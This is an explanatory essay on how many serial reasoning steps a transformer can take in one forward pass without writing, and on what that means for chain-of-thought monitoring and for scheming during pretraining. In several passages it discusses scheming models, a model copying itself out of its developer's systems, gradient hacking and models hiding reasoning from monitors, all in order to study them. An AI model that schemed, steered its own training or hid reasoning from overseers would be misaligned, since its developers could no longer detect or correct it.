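# Limits on multi-step planning inside a single transformer forward pass

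## Why planning without writing matters during training

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Nearly all the leading models are transformers, which pass the text through a fixed stack of processing stages, called layers, once for each new piece they produce. A hard question gets the same number of layers as an easy one, which limits how much step-by-step reasoning the network can do before it has to produce any text.

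The limit matters for safety because people can read what a model writes but mostly cannot read its internal computation. It also bears on pretraining, the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of existing text. Pretraining typically takes most of the computing power and data used to train a model, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) warns that tendencies learned this early may be hard to overwrite. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, raised a related concern in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). A model with goals its developers never intended could misbehave during training, so a safety test just before release would come too late. Whether that worry extends to pretraining depends partly on what a model can work out without writing anything down.

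### One sentence through the network

Before a transformer processes the text "The dog chased its", software splits it into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. This text has four tokens, one per word. A lookup table then turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, which also carries information about the token's position in the sentence. The numbers the network computes from these four vectors are its activations. They change with every input, unlike the network's weights, the billions of settings that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the network runs.

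Each layer has two parts. The first is attention, which moves information between positions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes how an attention head reads the vectors at the current position and all earlier ones, computes a weight for each, combines information from them according to those weights and writes the result to the current position. Each layer has many heads working in parallel. In the example, the vector above "its" might take in something about "dog" (the owner of whatever comes next) and something about "chased". The second part, a small network called a multi-layer perceptron, processes each position separately.

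Both parts add their results to the existing vector, which *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes as a shared channel running up through all the layers. The next layer does the same with its own weights. After the top layer, the network converts the vector above "its" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. For example, "tail" might get 40 per cent, "prey" 10 per cent and "owner" 5 per cent. This whole process, from input tokens to a prediction of the next token, is called a forward pass.

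What an activation represents is rarely obvious, even to the people who built the network. Developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research that tries to recover the learned mechanisms.

### Why information has to come back as text

Suppose that layer 20, at the position of "dog", detects that the sentence is the start of a joke. Layer 21 and every layer above it can use that result, at the same position or any later one. Layer 5 can't use it at any position, because it takes its input from layer 4 and no connection runs from layer 20 back down. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) depicts the network as a grid, with layers stacked vertically and tokens running from left to right. Hidden information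 can move only up or right. In a transformer, even a move to the right uses up a layer, because attention takes its input from the layer below. Whatever path information takes across the sentence, it therefore reaches the top after a fixed number of moves.

What a transformer's upper layers compute can reach its lowest layer only through a generated token. When a model generates text, a program picks a token, such as "tail", according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The new token enters at the lowest layer, so layer 1 can now use what the upper layers worked out, but only as much of it as the choice of that token reveals. A network with 60 layers can do 60 layers of computation in a row if it must answer immediately. If it first writes 500 tokens and reads them back, it can do up to 30,000.

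Model builders have not escaped the limit by making their networks much deeper. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover et al., 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023.

Depth limits how much serial work a forward pass can do, meaning work in which a step cannot begin until an earlier one has finished. Steps that don't depend on each other can run in parallel. Eight people can add sixteen numbers in four rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs until one number is left. A treasure hunt with sixteen clues takes sixteen steps however many people join, because each clue gives the location of the next. A forward pass does an enormous amount of parallel work. Widening the network, with longer vectors and more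 attention heads, lets it do more work at each step but doesn't increase the number of steps it can do in sequence.

Chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes and reads back before it answers. Latent reasoning stays in the activations, with no written intermediate steps. The best-known account of how the two relate is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by a group including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. They start from the idea of working memory, which holds intermediate results for use in further reasoning. They argue that in a transformer, any sufficiently long chain of serial steps has to pass through the chain of thought at some point, because there is no other route from later layers to earlier ones, and that hard tasks therefore require the model to reason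 in writing.

Korbak and colleagues want models to need written text for long reasoning, because a monitor can read that text. If the most dangerous things a model could do, such as copying itself out of its developer's computers unnoticed, take long reasoning, then some of that reasoning would have to appear in writing. They distinguish this necessity from propensity, the habit many models have of reasoning in writing even when they don't need to. The necessity lasts as long as the architecture stays the same and the task is hard enough, whereas the habit can fade, or a model that knows it is being observed can override it.

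They also acknowledge that although some reasoning must appear in the text, the incriminating part need not. They leave open whether the worst harms need difficult reasoning at all. The structural fact is hardly disputed, but almost everything people want to conclude from it depends on how long "sufficiently long" is, and they don't give a number.

### Generating text and learning from it

When a model generates text, its input at each step is the user's words plus everything it has written so far, including any mistakes.

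In pretraining, by contrast, the network makes each prediction from the document's own text, whatever it predicted earlier. Suppose a training document contains the sentence "The dog chased its owner". After "its", the network gives "tail" a probability of 40 per cent and "owner" only 5 per cent. The training software computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual next token. Here the penalty is about 3.0; at a probability of 50 per cent it would have been 0.7. The software then adjusts the weights to make "owner" a little more likely in such a context. The next prediction starts from "The dog chased its owner", even though the network favoured "tail".

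Training uses teacher forcing, which means the model predicts each token from the real preceding text, never from its own output. Since the whole document is available from the start, the software can process all positions in parallel, layer by layer, with a mask that keeps each position from seeing later tokens. A document of a thousand tokens yields about a thousand predictions in one forward pass, and each prediction relies on a single pass through the layers.

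Pretraining text can still contain reasoning, such as worked solutions in a textbook or characters in a novel who plot aloud. The network therefore often has someone else's written reasoning in its context when it predicts the next word, but it never writes any of its own.

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, distinguish teacher-forced training from inference and show that teacher forcing can hinder learning to plan. In their small planning task, the model sees a map on which several paths leave a common starting point, with a goal at the end of one path, and has to write out the route. Only the first step is difficult, because it requires looking ahead to see which path leads to the goal. Under teacher forcing, the model is given the correct route so far at every later step, so it can simply look up the neighbour of the last point. According to *Looking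 beyond the next token* (2025), the model therefore learns the easy continuation but gets too little training signal for the first step, on which the rest of the route depends. When it later has to rely on its own predictions, it takes a wrong first step and the errors accumulate.

Both the transformer and a rival architecture, Mamba, failed the task in this way, though the task is simple to learn by other means. In preliminary tests, training a model to predict several tokens ahead removed the failure. These results are evidence about what models learn from teacher forcing in one artificial setting. They don't establish what a network of a given depth could compute with suitable training.

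Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it gets. Developers then train it to follow instructions and, for reasoning models, to write long chains of thought before answering. In those later stages, the model does read its own words.

### The argument from the missing notes

Some people in AI safety debates have used these facts to build a four-premise argument that pretraining, at least, is safe from scheming.

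1. A model in pretraining reads nothing that it has written.
2. Its reasoning must therefore fit into one forward pass.
3. One forward pass has too few serial steps for the model to form a harmful plan.
4. Without notes, no plan survives from one pass to the next.

The conclusion is that a model in pretraining cannot form a harmful plan and carry it out.

The claim that the model reads none of its own output describes teacher forcing. It applies only to the training computation, since engineers can pause pretraining at any point and let the partly trained model generate text, which it then reads. The argument is that reasoning must fit into one forward pass because information flows upward through the layers and none of the model's own tokens return as input. Korbak and colleagues use the same fact about information flow to argue that long reasoning leaves a written trace. The argument here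 infers from the absence of writing that no long reasoning took place.

Proponents of the claim about too few steps often cite arithmetic. GPT-4 was bad at multiplying two five-digit numbers when it had to answer at once, and plotting against its developers seems harder than multiplication. Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer more formal support. They measure depth with tools from complexity theory and expect a network of limited depth to struggle to do much planning within a single pass. The point about notes extends the same reasoning across passes. If a pass arrives at a plan but writes none of it down, the next pass has no text from which to recover it.

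The conclusion is about forming a plan and carrying it out, while the premise about notes also concerns retaining it. A limit on one of these three abilities does not necessarily limit the others.

Forming a plan means getting from a goal and a view of one's situation to a course of action, and the number of serial steps this takes depends on the plan. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a long report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, discusses models that behave well in training in order to gain power later. Such a model needs to know that it is in training, have a goal that reaches beyond the current training episode, and see good performance now as a means to that power. Some of that could be standing knowledge in the weights, but the model would have to work out the rest on the spot. Forming a plan may also be worrying by itself. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz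 in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), counts scheming within a single forward pass as misalignment if it influences the model's output or plausibly could, and this definition does not require the scheme to last.

A model can use a plan later only if the plan is stored somewhere. During training, teacher forcing rules out storing it in the model's own text. Activations can store it within a document, because later positions can attend to what the network computed at earlier positions, though only from a higher layer. Only the weights carry over from one document to the next, and the training procedure updates them to improve predictions.

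During pretraining, a model outputs only probabilities, which the software compares with the real next token and then discards. No person reads them and no tool acts on them. Their only lasting effect is on the model's weights, so a model that wanted to act at this stage could do so only by changing its predictions to try to steer its own training. Researchers call this gradient hacking. The schemer in *Scheming AIs* just performs well during pretraining and waits to act until afterward, when it has tools and reads its own output.

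## Calculating how many serial steps one pass allows

Testing the premise that one forward pass has too few serial steps for a harmful plan requires a way to count steps. It is unclear what should count as a layer, which is the obvious unit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that some operations only normalise a vector, while attention does much more than a simple linear map. They instead use a measure from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time, memory or hardware a problem requires.

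### Circuit depth

A circuit is a calculation drawn as a diagram, in which wires carry values through simple operations, called gates, without looping back. The circuit's size is the number of gates it has, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. For example, adding sixteen numbers takes fifteen additions. Keeping a running total gives a circuit of depth 15, but adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs until one remains, gives a circuit of depth 4. How serial a problem is depends on the depth of its shallowest circuit.

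In a Boolean circuit, every wire carries a 0 or a 1, and the basic gates are AND, OR and NOT. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a problem whose inputs vary in length needs a family of circuits, one for each length n. Complexity theorists usually let circuit size grow as fast as a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, and then ask how fast the depth has to grow. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu et al., 2024) defines the classes that matter for transformers, and the table follows its definitions. Each class in the table contains the ones above it.

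| Class | Gates | Depth as n grows | A problem in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | NOT, and AND and OR with any number of inputs | Constant | Are all the bits 1? |
| TC⁰ | The same, plus majority gates, which output 1 when more than half their inputs are 1 | Constant | Multiply two numbers |
| NC¹ | NOT, and AND and OR with two inputs | Proportional to log n | Track five cups through a series of shuffles |
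| NC | As for NC¹ | A fixed power of log n | Is there a route between two points on a map? |
| P | Any algorithm that runs in polynomial time | No limit | Does a conclusion follow from a set of if-then rules? |

### One pass as a shallow circuit

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute only functions in TC⁰ in a single forward pass. Attention at each position adds up contributions from up to n tokens, and circuits with majority gates can compute such a sum in constant depth. Each layer therefore adds a constant amount of depth, and a longer text makes the circuit wider but not deeper.

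The proof assumes that the numbers inside the network have on the order of log n bits, which is enough to record a position in the text but too little to pack a long text into one vector. Precision has to be limited somehow, because earlier theorists had shown that transformers with infinitely precise numbers could, under generous assumptions, imitate any computer. The limit can be looser than log n bits, though, since *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the bound to far higher precision than any practical machine would use.

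Real models use 16 or 32 bits per number whatever the length of the text, and their hardware rounds after every addition, whereas earlier proofs assumed an exact sum with one rounding at the end. Li and colleagues found that with a constant number of bits and rounding at every step, a single pass falls into AC⁰, a class of circuits that cannot tell whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s. For numbers with on the order of log n bits and a fixed decimal point, they confirmed the TC⁰ bound, but they left open whether it holds under this kind of rounding when the numbers also have exponents, as floating-point numbers do.

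Multiplication is in TC⁰, so the depth it requires does not grow with the length of the numbers. This weakens the argument from arithmetic, because GPT-4's trouble multiplying two five-digit numbers is not evidence that the problem eventually exceeds every fixed depth. The trouble must have another cause, perhaps what GPT-4 learned, or a learned method that needed more layers than the model had.

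To show that a problem is beyond a single pass, a theorist has to prove that it lies outside TC⁰, and nobody has done so for most of the interesting problems. One example is finding the final order of the five cups after someone shuffles them n times, each time in one of the 120 possible ways. Li and colleagues rely on a 1986 theorem by David Barrington, which implies that every problem in NC¹ can be translated into this one. If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, no transformer of fixed depth can solve the cup problem at every length in one pass. Almost all complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller, but nobody has proved it. For harder problems, such as reasoning from if-then rules, the weaker conjecture that TC⁰ differs from P is enough.

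Conjectures in this field are now less likely to stay open. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson describes a run of AI proofs that includes VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. P ≠ NP itself was still unproved on 25 November 2026, though Aaronson felt that a proof "is not far". Even that proof would not separate TC⁰ from NC¹, since both lie inside P. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists forty families of results in theoretical computer science as of 7 October, and no such separation appears in their titles.

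### What written steps add

Li and colleagues proved that a transformer that writes T intermediate tokens can compute any circuit with T gates, however deep. Their construction uses one token per gate. The position encodings, the numbers that mark each place in the text, specify how the gates are connected. At each step, attention fetches the values of the next gate's two inputs from earlier in the text, the multi-layer perceptron computes the gate, and the network writes the result as a token. Later passes can use that value as an input, however many steps it took to compute.

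A very short chain of thought adds little to what a transformer can compute. Suppose the input has 1,024 tokens and the model writes ten intermediate tokens, each a 0 or a 1, so only 1,024 chains are possible. A circuit can try all of them in parallel, check which one the model would have written, and read off the answer, all in constant depth. Li and colleagues used this argument to show that a transformer that writes a number of steps proportional to log n, where n is the number of input tokens, stays in the same complexity class as one that writes none.

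Longer chains extend what the model can compute. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that a number of steps proportional to n is enough to simulate any finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that updates once per input symbol. A finite automaton can solve the cup problem, with the 120 orders as its states. With polynomially many steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. These constructions rely on idealised attention and slightly modified normalisation. They show that a transformer with these abilities could exist, but training might never produce one.

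Li and colleagues also trained small transformers to test whether the benefit came from extra depth. A written chain also gives a network more labels to learn from, so they compared networks that wrote down the order after each shuffle with networks that received the same intermediate orders as training labels but could not read them back. On the cup problem, the networks without a chain mostly stayed near 20 per cent accuracy, which is chance when the answer is one of five numbers. Only the networks that wrote out the chain solved it well. On addition modulo 7, which lies in TC⁰, shallow networks did well from the labels alone at moderate lengths.

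### Depth that grows with the logarithm of length

No real network has to handle texts of unlimited length, so it is more useful to know how many layers are enough for a given length. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that for a text of length n, a number of layers proportional to log n is enough to simulate finite automata and to determine whether two points in a graph are connected. The extra depth can come from repeating the same block of layers or from adding new ones.

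The network can track the cups by merging neighbouring shuffles in pairs, because two shuffles in a row amount to one combined shuffle. It then merges the results in the same way, without computing the order of the cups at any point in between. Eight shuffles take three rounds of merging. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that, with this method, 32 layers are enough for about 107 shuffles and 80 layers for about 440,000.

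To check what networks learn in practice, they also trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on a version of the puzzle that uses only 60 of the 120 rearrangements, and recorded how many shuffles each could follow with at least 95 per cent accuracy. Each doubling of the number of shuffles took about 4.8 more layers, and the fitted line predicts roughly 310 shuffles for a 24-layer network. Width helped far less. Doubling the width of a six-layer network let it follow only about seven more shuffles.

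He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers on the same puzzle. Their networks tracked about 8 shuffles with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. The line fitted by Merrill and Sabharwal would give an eight-layer network only about 31. The two groups measured success somewhat differently, but a gap of more than threefold at the same depth suggests that training matters a great deal. In both experiments, networks tracked more shuffles than they had layers, so the number of layers does not cap the number of steps a person would see in the problem.

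### Opaque serial depth

Complexity classes describe how depth grows, but they do not give a figure for a particular model. In March 2026, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind proposed a measure that does, called opaque serial depth. It is the longest chain of serial steps a model can run between two points that a person can read, such as two tokens.

Their definition starts with a network that computes a function f and has S parameters:

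Depth(f) = the smallest possible value, over all circuits that compute f with size polynomial in S, of the longest path through the circuit.

The size limit excludes lookup tables. A table with the right output for every possible input can be shallower than a very deep network, but it would be exponentially large, and its existence would hardly show that the network does no serial reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the measure from one network to a whole conversation by connecting a copy of the network for each generated token and marking certain points in the combined circuit as readable. For each readable point, they take the depth of the function that computes it from the readable points before it. The opaque serial depth is the largest of these values.

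In an ordinary transformer every token is readable, so the longest unreadable stretch of computation is a single forward pass. Deciding what counts as readable takes judgement. If people could no longer understand a model's chain of thought, its tokens would stop counting as readable, and the opaque serial depth would grow roughly in proportion to the number of tokens in the chain.

The gates in this definition work on ordinary numbers instead of bits. One kind combines two numbers with an associative operation, such as addition, multiplication or taking the maximum. The other applies a reasonably smooth function, which may be defined piecewise, to one number. Each gate counts as one serial step.

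Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is infeasible, so the algorithm measures the depth of the network's own computation. It starts at a readable output and works backwards, adding the depth of each operation to the greatest depth among its inputs, and stops wherever it reaches another readable point. An operation that combines k numbers, such as a long sum, has a depth of log₂ k, rounded up, because the numbers can be combined in pairs.

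Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit ends with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Part of the network | Multiply by weights | Add up four results | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | none, as there is one input | 1 | 2 |
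| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | none | 3 |
| Total | | | | 9 |

The four units in a layer work in parallel, so their steps count only once. With eight units in each hidden layer, each of the two sums would take 3 steps instead of 2, and the total would rise only to 11.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same calculation by hand for Gemma 3, a family of Google models with publicly available weights. These are the results for the longest text each model supports.

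| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

For the 1B model, the bound is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the text. At 32,768 tokens, the logarithm is 15 and the bound is 4,490. Text length has little effect because 22 of the 26 layers attend only to a window of 512 tokens. The other four can attend to the whole text, and doubling its length adds two operations to each of them.

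A transformer with L layers and activation vectors of D numbers can perform at most O(L(log T + log D)) serial steps in one pass over T tokens, where O omits constant factors. Every layer sums over vectors of length D, which takes about log D steps, and attention also sums over up to T tokens, which takes about log T steps. The layers run one after another, so the total is proportional to L. Making a model wider or giving it longer texts barely raises the bound. From the 1B model to the 27B model, the number of parameters rises about 27-fold and the bound 2.6-fold.

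The figure of 4,490 counts serial operations, which are smaller than the steps in an argument. In the 1B model, a layer with the 512-token window takes 169 operations. Attention accounts for 71, the multi-layer perceptron for 28, and adding the results back to the running vector for 2. The remaining 68 come from four rounds of normalisation, which keep the numbers in a manageable range and do no reasoning in any ordinary sense. Looking up a single fact might take several layers, and therefore many hundreds of operations.

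The figures are also upper bounds, since another circuit that computes the same function might be much shallower. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote a program that does the calculation in seconds. For the same 1B model, it gives a higher figure, 5,728, because it misses shortcuts that a person would notice. Neither number measures how many serial steps the model actually uses.

Comparisons between architectures need the same care. The program gives 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the network's parts, and 11,268 for the dense Gemma 3 12B. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take this as a sign that mixture-of-experts models are shallower. But their example has 28 layers, compared with Gemma's 48, as well as narrower vectors and a text of only 512 tokens, so the mixture-of-experts design may account for little of the difference.

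### Which planning is serial

Brown-Cohen and colleagues connect depth with planning through the Markov decision process, a standard model of choice under uncertainty. It specifies a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads to each next state, and a reward. Planning means finding the actions with the highest expected reward over time. For example, a traveller may have to choose between trains that might run late. The value of catching the first train depends on her best choice at each station where she might be stranded, which in turn depends on the choices after it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues base their doubt about planning within a single pass on a 1987 paper by Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis, which they cite for the result that, under widely believed conjectures, no low-depth circuit solves the planning problem in general.

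Polynomially many written steps would be enough to solve such a problem, so writing should make a real difference here. That isn't true of every planning problem that a single pass cannot solve. In their 2022 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal also list classical AI planning, in which a program gets a description of what each action requires and changes and must find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. The general form of this problem is so hard that a chain of thought of any reasonable length would probably fail too, so it is poor evidence of how much a model loses by not writing.

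Much everyday planning is easier than either. If the outcome of each action is certain and the planner only needs to know whether it can reach a goal, the problem is to find a route through a graph, a set of points joined by links. The number of rounds this takes grows only with the logarithm of the number of points.

Suppose a prompt lists eight links, from A to B, B to C and so on to H to I, and asks where someone who starts at A will end up. Following the links one by one takes eight lookups. But the prompt gives all the links at once, so the lookups don't have to happen one after another. Each point can keep a pointer, which at first leads to the next point. In every round, each pointer moves to wherever its current target points.

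| | Links covered by A's pointer | Pointers |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | A→B, B→C, C→D, D→E, E→F, F→G, G→H, H→I |
| After round 1 | 2 | A→C, B→D, C→E, D→F, E→G, F→H, G→I |
| After round 2 | 4 | A→E, B→F, C→G, D→H, E→I |
| After round 3 | 8 | A→I |

The table leaves out pointers that have already reached I. Since the distance doubles each round, eight links take three rounds, sixteen take four, and a thousand take ten.

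Attention is well suited to this because the position that holds the link from A to B can find the link that starts at B and copy its destination, while every other position does the same with its own link. A left-to-right transformer can attend only to earlier positions, so the prompt would have to list the links from last to first, or repeat them.

Real maps have several links leaving each point, so the network needs more tokens to work with. For a map of n points, Merrill and Sabharwal's 2025 construction takes a table of all direct links as input, followed by n³ blank tokens, one for each way of going from one point to another through a third. It uses 18 layers for preparation and reading out, and two for each doubling. A 32-layer model can therefore do seven doublings, enough for a map of 128 points, and needs about two million blank tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal describe the limits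 for an 80-layer model as practically unbounded because its depth would be enough for 2.1 billion points, but the same layout would then need around 10²⁸ blank tokens.

Doubling also has a logical limit, which if-then rules illustrate. A rule with one condition ("if the door is open, the cat gets out") works like a link, so doubling can shorten a chain of them. When rules can have two conditions, a conclusion may depend on two separate lines of reasoning, each with its own branches. Deciding what follows from such rules is as hard as any problem in P, and Merrill and Sabharwal note that even depth proportional to log n cannot solve it in general unless NC equals P. Doubling can therefore shorten the planning of a drive between two towns, which only requires following links, but it may not help with a plan in which each move needs several earlier results.

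### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

Doubling works in the example because every link has its own position in the text from the start, whereas facts learned in training have no such positions. Suppose a prompt asks where the sister of a novel's author went to school, and the model has to answer from memory. The prompt doesn't name the author, so until some layer retrieves the name, no vector in the network represents that person and no layer can look up the sister. The model must likewise identify the sister before it can look up her school. Each lookup must therefore happen in a higher layer than the one before it.

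To use doubling here, the network would need to look up the sister of everyone who might be the author before it knew who the author was. A model may have facts about millions of people, but a short prompt gives it only a few dozen positions to work with. The weights could instead store the combined facts, linking the novel directly to the author's sister. But the number of combinations grows quickly, since a thousand kinds of relation make a million ordered pairs for each person the model knows about.

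There are exceptions. If the prompt narrows the author down to three people, the network could look up each candidate's sister in parallel and discard two of the results later. Training text may also state a combined fact outright. But in general, a chain of eight stored facts probably takes eight lookups in sequence, whereas a chain of eight links given in the prompt takes three rounds. Experiments are needed to determine how often real models manage even two lookups in sequence. The difference between stored facts and facts in the prompt matters for a model that might scheme, because much of what it would need to know, such as how developers train and test models, would normally be in its weights.

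### What the bounds leave open for short problems

The theorems about TC⁰ are asymptotic, meaning that they hold for sufficiently long inputs, but they don't establish how long is sufficient. Merrill and Sabharwal made this point in 2022 and noted that transformers might easily solve the same problems when the input is short. A fixed network that handles twenty shuffles easily but fails at a thousand would not contradict the theorems.

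These results also mostly concern the worst case. A problem lies outside TC⁰ if every family of shallow circuits gets some inputs wrong, even if only one in a billion. He and colleagues therefore define the ceiling of a task as the best average accuracy that shallow circuits can reach over its inputs. For long series of shuffles in the 60-arrangement puzzle, the ceiling is about one in 60, the same as guessing, provided that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹. Their small transformers trained to write the running result were right every time at lengths up to 128, but accuracy fell to about 1.7 per cent, close to that ceiling, when He and colleagues replaced the written chain with uninformative tokens.

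Few tasks that people care about have a known ceiling. He and colleagues do not know the ceiling for the mathematics benchmarks they also tested. The worst-case result about Markov decision processes does not provide one for typical planning situations, since a shallow network might plan well in nearly all of them and fail only in contrived ones.

Failure on a serial task is also weak evidence of a depth limit. He and colleagues gave Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters a version of the puzzle in words, as a series of rotations of an object. Without a chain of thought, no model scored above 3 per cent, even with only four rotations. With a full chain of thought, the largest model scored 62 per cent on four rotations. They present this as agreeing with their theory, but four steps is a very short series, and their own two-layer networks tracked about eight. The Qwen3 models also did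 no better on two other puzzles that shallow circuits can solve perfectly. Depth cannot explain those failures. More likely, the models had never learned to solve such puzzles without a chain of thought.

The small networks also learned to do less than a circuit could. On one of the two easier puzzles, networks without a chain of thought reached only 25 per cent accuracy at length 128, although 100 per cent was possible. A trained model may therefore do less than a bound on its depth allows, though it may also do more than its layer count suggests.

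Whether the premise about harmful plans holds depends on how long the plan is. The theorems give good reason to doubt that a single pass could work through a long plan in which every move depends on several earlier results, but they don't rule out a plan with four or five dependent steps for a network with dozens of layers.

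## Testing whether a model can combine two facts silently

Researchers use two-hop questions to test whether a model can follow a chain of two facts, the shortest possible, from memory. To answer such a question, the model needs the first fact to look up the second. An example is "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" She was born in 1984, and the 1984 Games took place in Los Angeles, so the answer is the United States. The year 1984 is the bridge entity, the unstated answer to the first step that the model needs for the second.

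If a model can't write down an intermediate answer such as "1984", it has to retrieve the year in one layer and use it in a higher one. A model that can't do even this is unlikely to be able to plot without writing out its reasoning.

### How the test works

The example comes from *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024), which describes what a fair test requires. First, the tester asks for each fact separately and counts the combined question only if the model gets both right, because a model that doesn't know when Johansson was born lacks one of the facts it needs to combine.

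The tester then asks the two-hop question and tells the model to give only the answer. Yang and colleagues throw out a reply such as "1984, United States", because the model has written the bridge entity before the answer and may have used it.

The model could still have guessed a correct answer, since the United States is a sensible guess for any question about host countries. To check for guessing, the tester removes information from the question and asks again.

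| Prompt | What it checks |
|---|---|
| In which year was Scarlett Johansson born? | Whether the model knows the first fact |
| Which country hosted the 1984 Summer Olympics? | Whether it knows the second fact |
| Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born? | Whether it can combine them |
| Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year the person was born? | Whether it can guess without the name |
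| Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year? | Whether it can guess from the topic alone |

If the model also answers "United States" to either of the last two prompts, the tester drops the question.

Memorised pairs are harder to rule out. Johansson is American, so her name and "United States" occur together in many documents, and a model could have learned to link them without first recalling 1984. A careful screening would therefore exclude the example, which Yang and colleagues use to illustrate the problem. A sound version would ask about someone whose name never appears in the same document as the host country's.

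Finally, the model answers the same question but may reason in writing. If it still fails, the failure comes from the question or the model's general ability rather than from the ban on written reasoning.

Yang and colleagues call the resulting score latent composability. Among the questions that survive the checks, it is:

latent composability = (questions where the model gets both single facts and the combination right) ÷ (questions where it gets both single facts right)

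### From the compositionality gap to SOCRATES

Ofir Press and colleagues ran one of the first tests of this kind. They measured the compositionality gap, which is the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong even though it can answer both of the underlying questions. They found a large gap in several models. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* that the gap persisted in models with up to 175 billion parameters.

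Press and colleagues tried to write questions that were unlikely to appear in training data, such as the calling code of the country a celebrity comes from. But they did not check how often the celebrity and the answer appeared together. Yang and colleagues searched Dolma, a public training corpus, and found documents containing both for 85 per cent of the questions and for 100 per cent of those about capital cities. Memorising these pairs could only increase the number of correct answers, so the true gap was probably wider than the measured one.

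Sohee Yang also led an earlier study, published in 2024, that tested for each of the two lookups separately. Her group found that models often completed the first lookup but failed at the second, and that results varied widely with the subject of the question. It remained unclear whether models could generally combine two facts silently, partly because they might have used shortcuts when they succeeded.

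Yang and colleagues built SOCRATES, the test with the full set of checks, from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They started with about 100,000 questions. Few developers publish their training data, so they searched 4.8 billion documents from six public corpora instead and removed every question whose subject and answer appeared together in any document. This left 7,232 questions, which they put to 41 models.

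| Bridge entity | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| A country | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| A year | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All questions | 8.4% | 7.6% |

When GPT-4o could write out its reasoning, its overall score rose from 7.6 to 92.8 per cent.

The overall scores are weak evidence about two-hop reasoning in general, because 6,975 of the 7,232 questions have a year as the intermediate answer. Most of those ask who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year someone was born. Only 166 have a country as the intermediate answer, and a typical one asks for the national anthem of the country where a certain university is located. The high scores on these country questions therefore rest on a small sample.

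Yang and colleagues suggest that models do better with countries because training text more often presents facts about countries together or already combined. Alternatively, a university's name may be so closely tied to its country that the model hardly needs a separate lookup. Yang and colleagues removed the obvious cases, such as the University of Washington, but less obvious ones could remain. A person's birth year is a more arbitrary fact, and the Johansson question belongs to this harder type.

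Average scores were about three times as high on a comparison set with the same mix of question types but no checks against shortcuts. Larger models scored only slightly higher than smaller ones from the same family when answering without written reasoning, but the gap was much larger when they wrote their reasoning out.

Still, some of the successes are hard to explain as memorized links between subject and answer. Yang and colleagues studied OLMo 7B, an open model whose complete training data is public, and found a dozen questions that it began to answer during pretraining after learning the two individual facts. No training sequence had contained both the subject and the answer.

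### Teaching models invented facts

A search of public documents can't prove that GPT-4o never saw a particular pair of names together. *The Two-Hop Curse* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) avoids this problem by using 693 chains of invented facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", where Showing is a city. Hay links the two facts needed to say where Russ's spouse was born, just as 1984 links the two facts in the question about the Olympics in Johansson's birth year.

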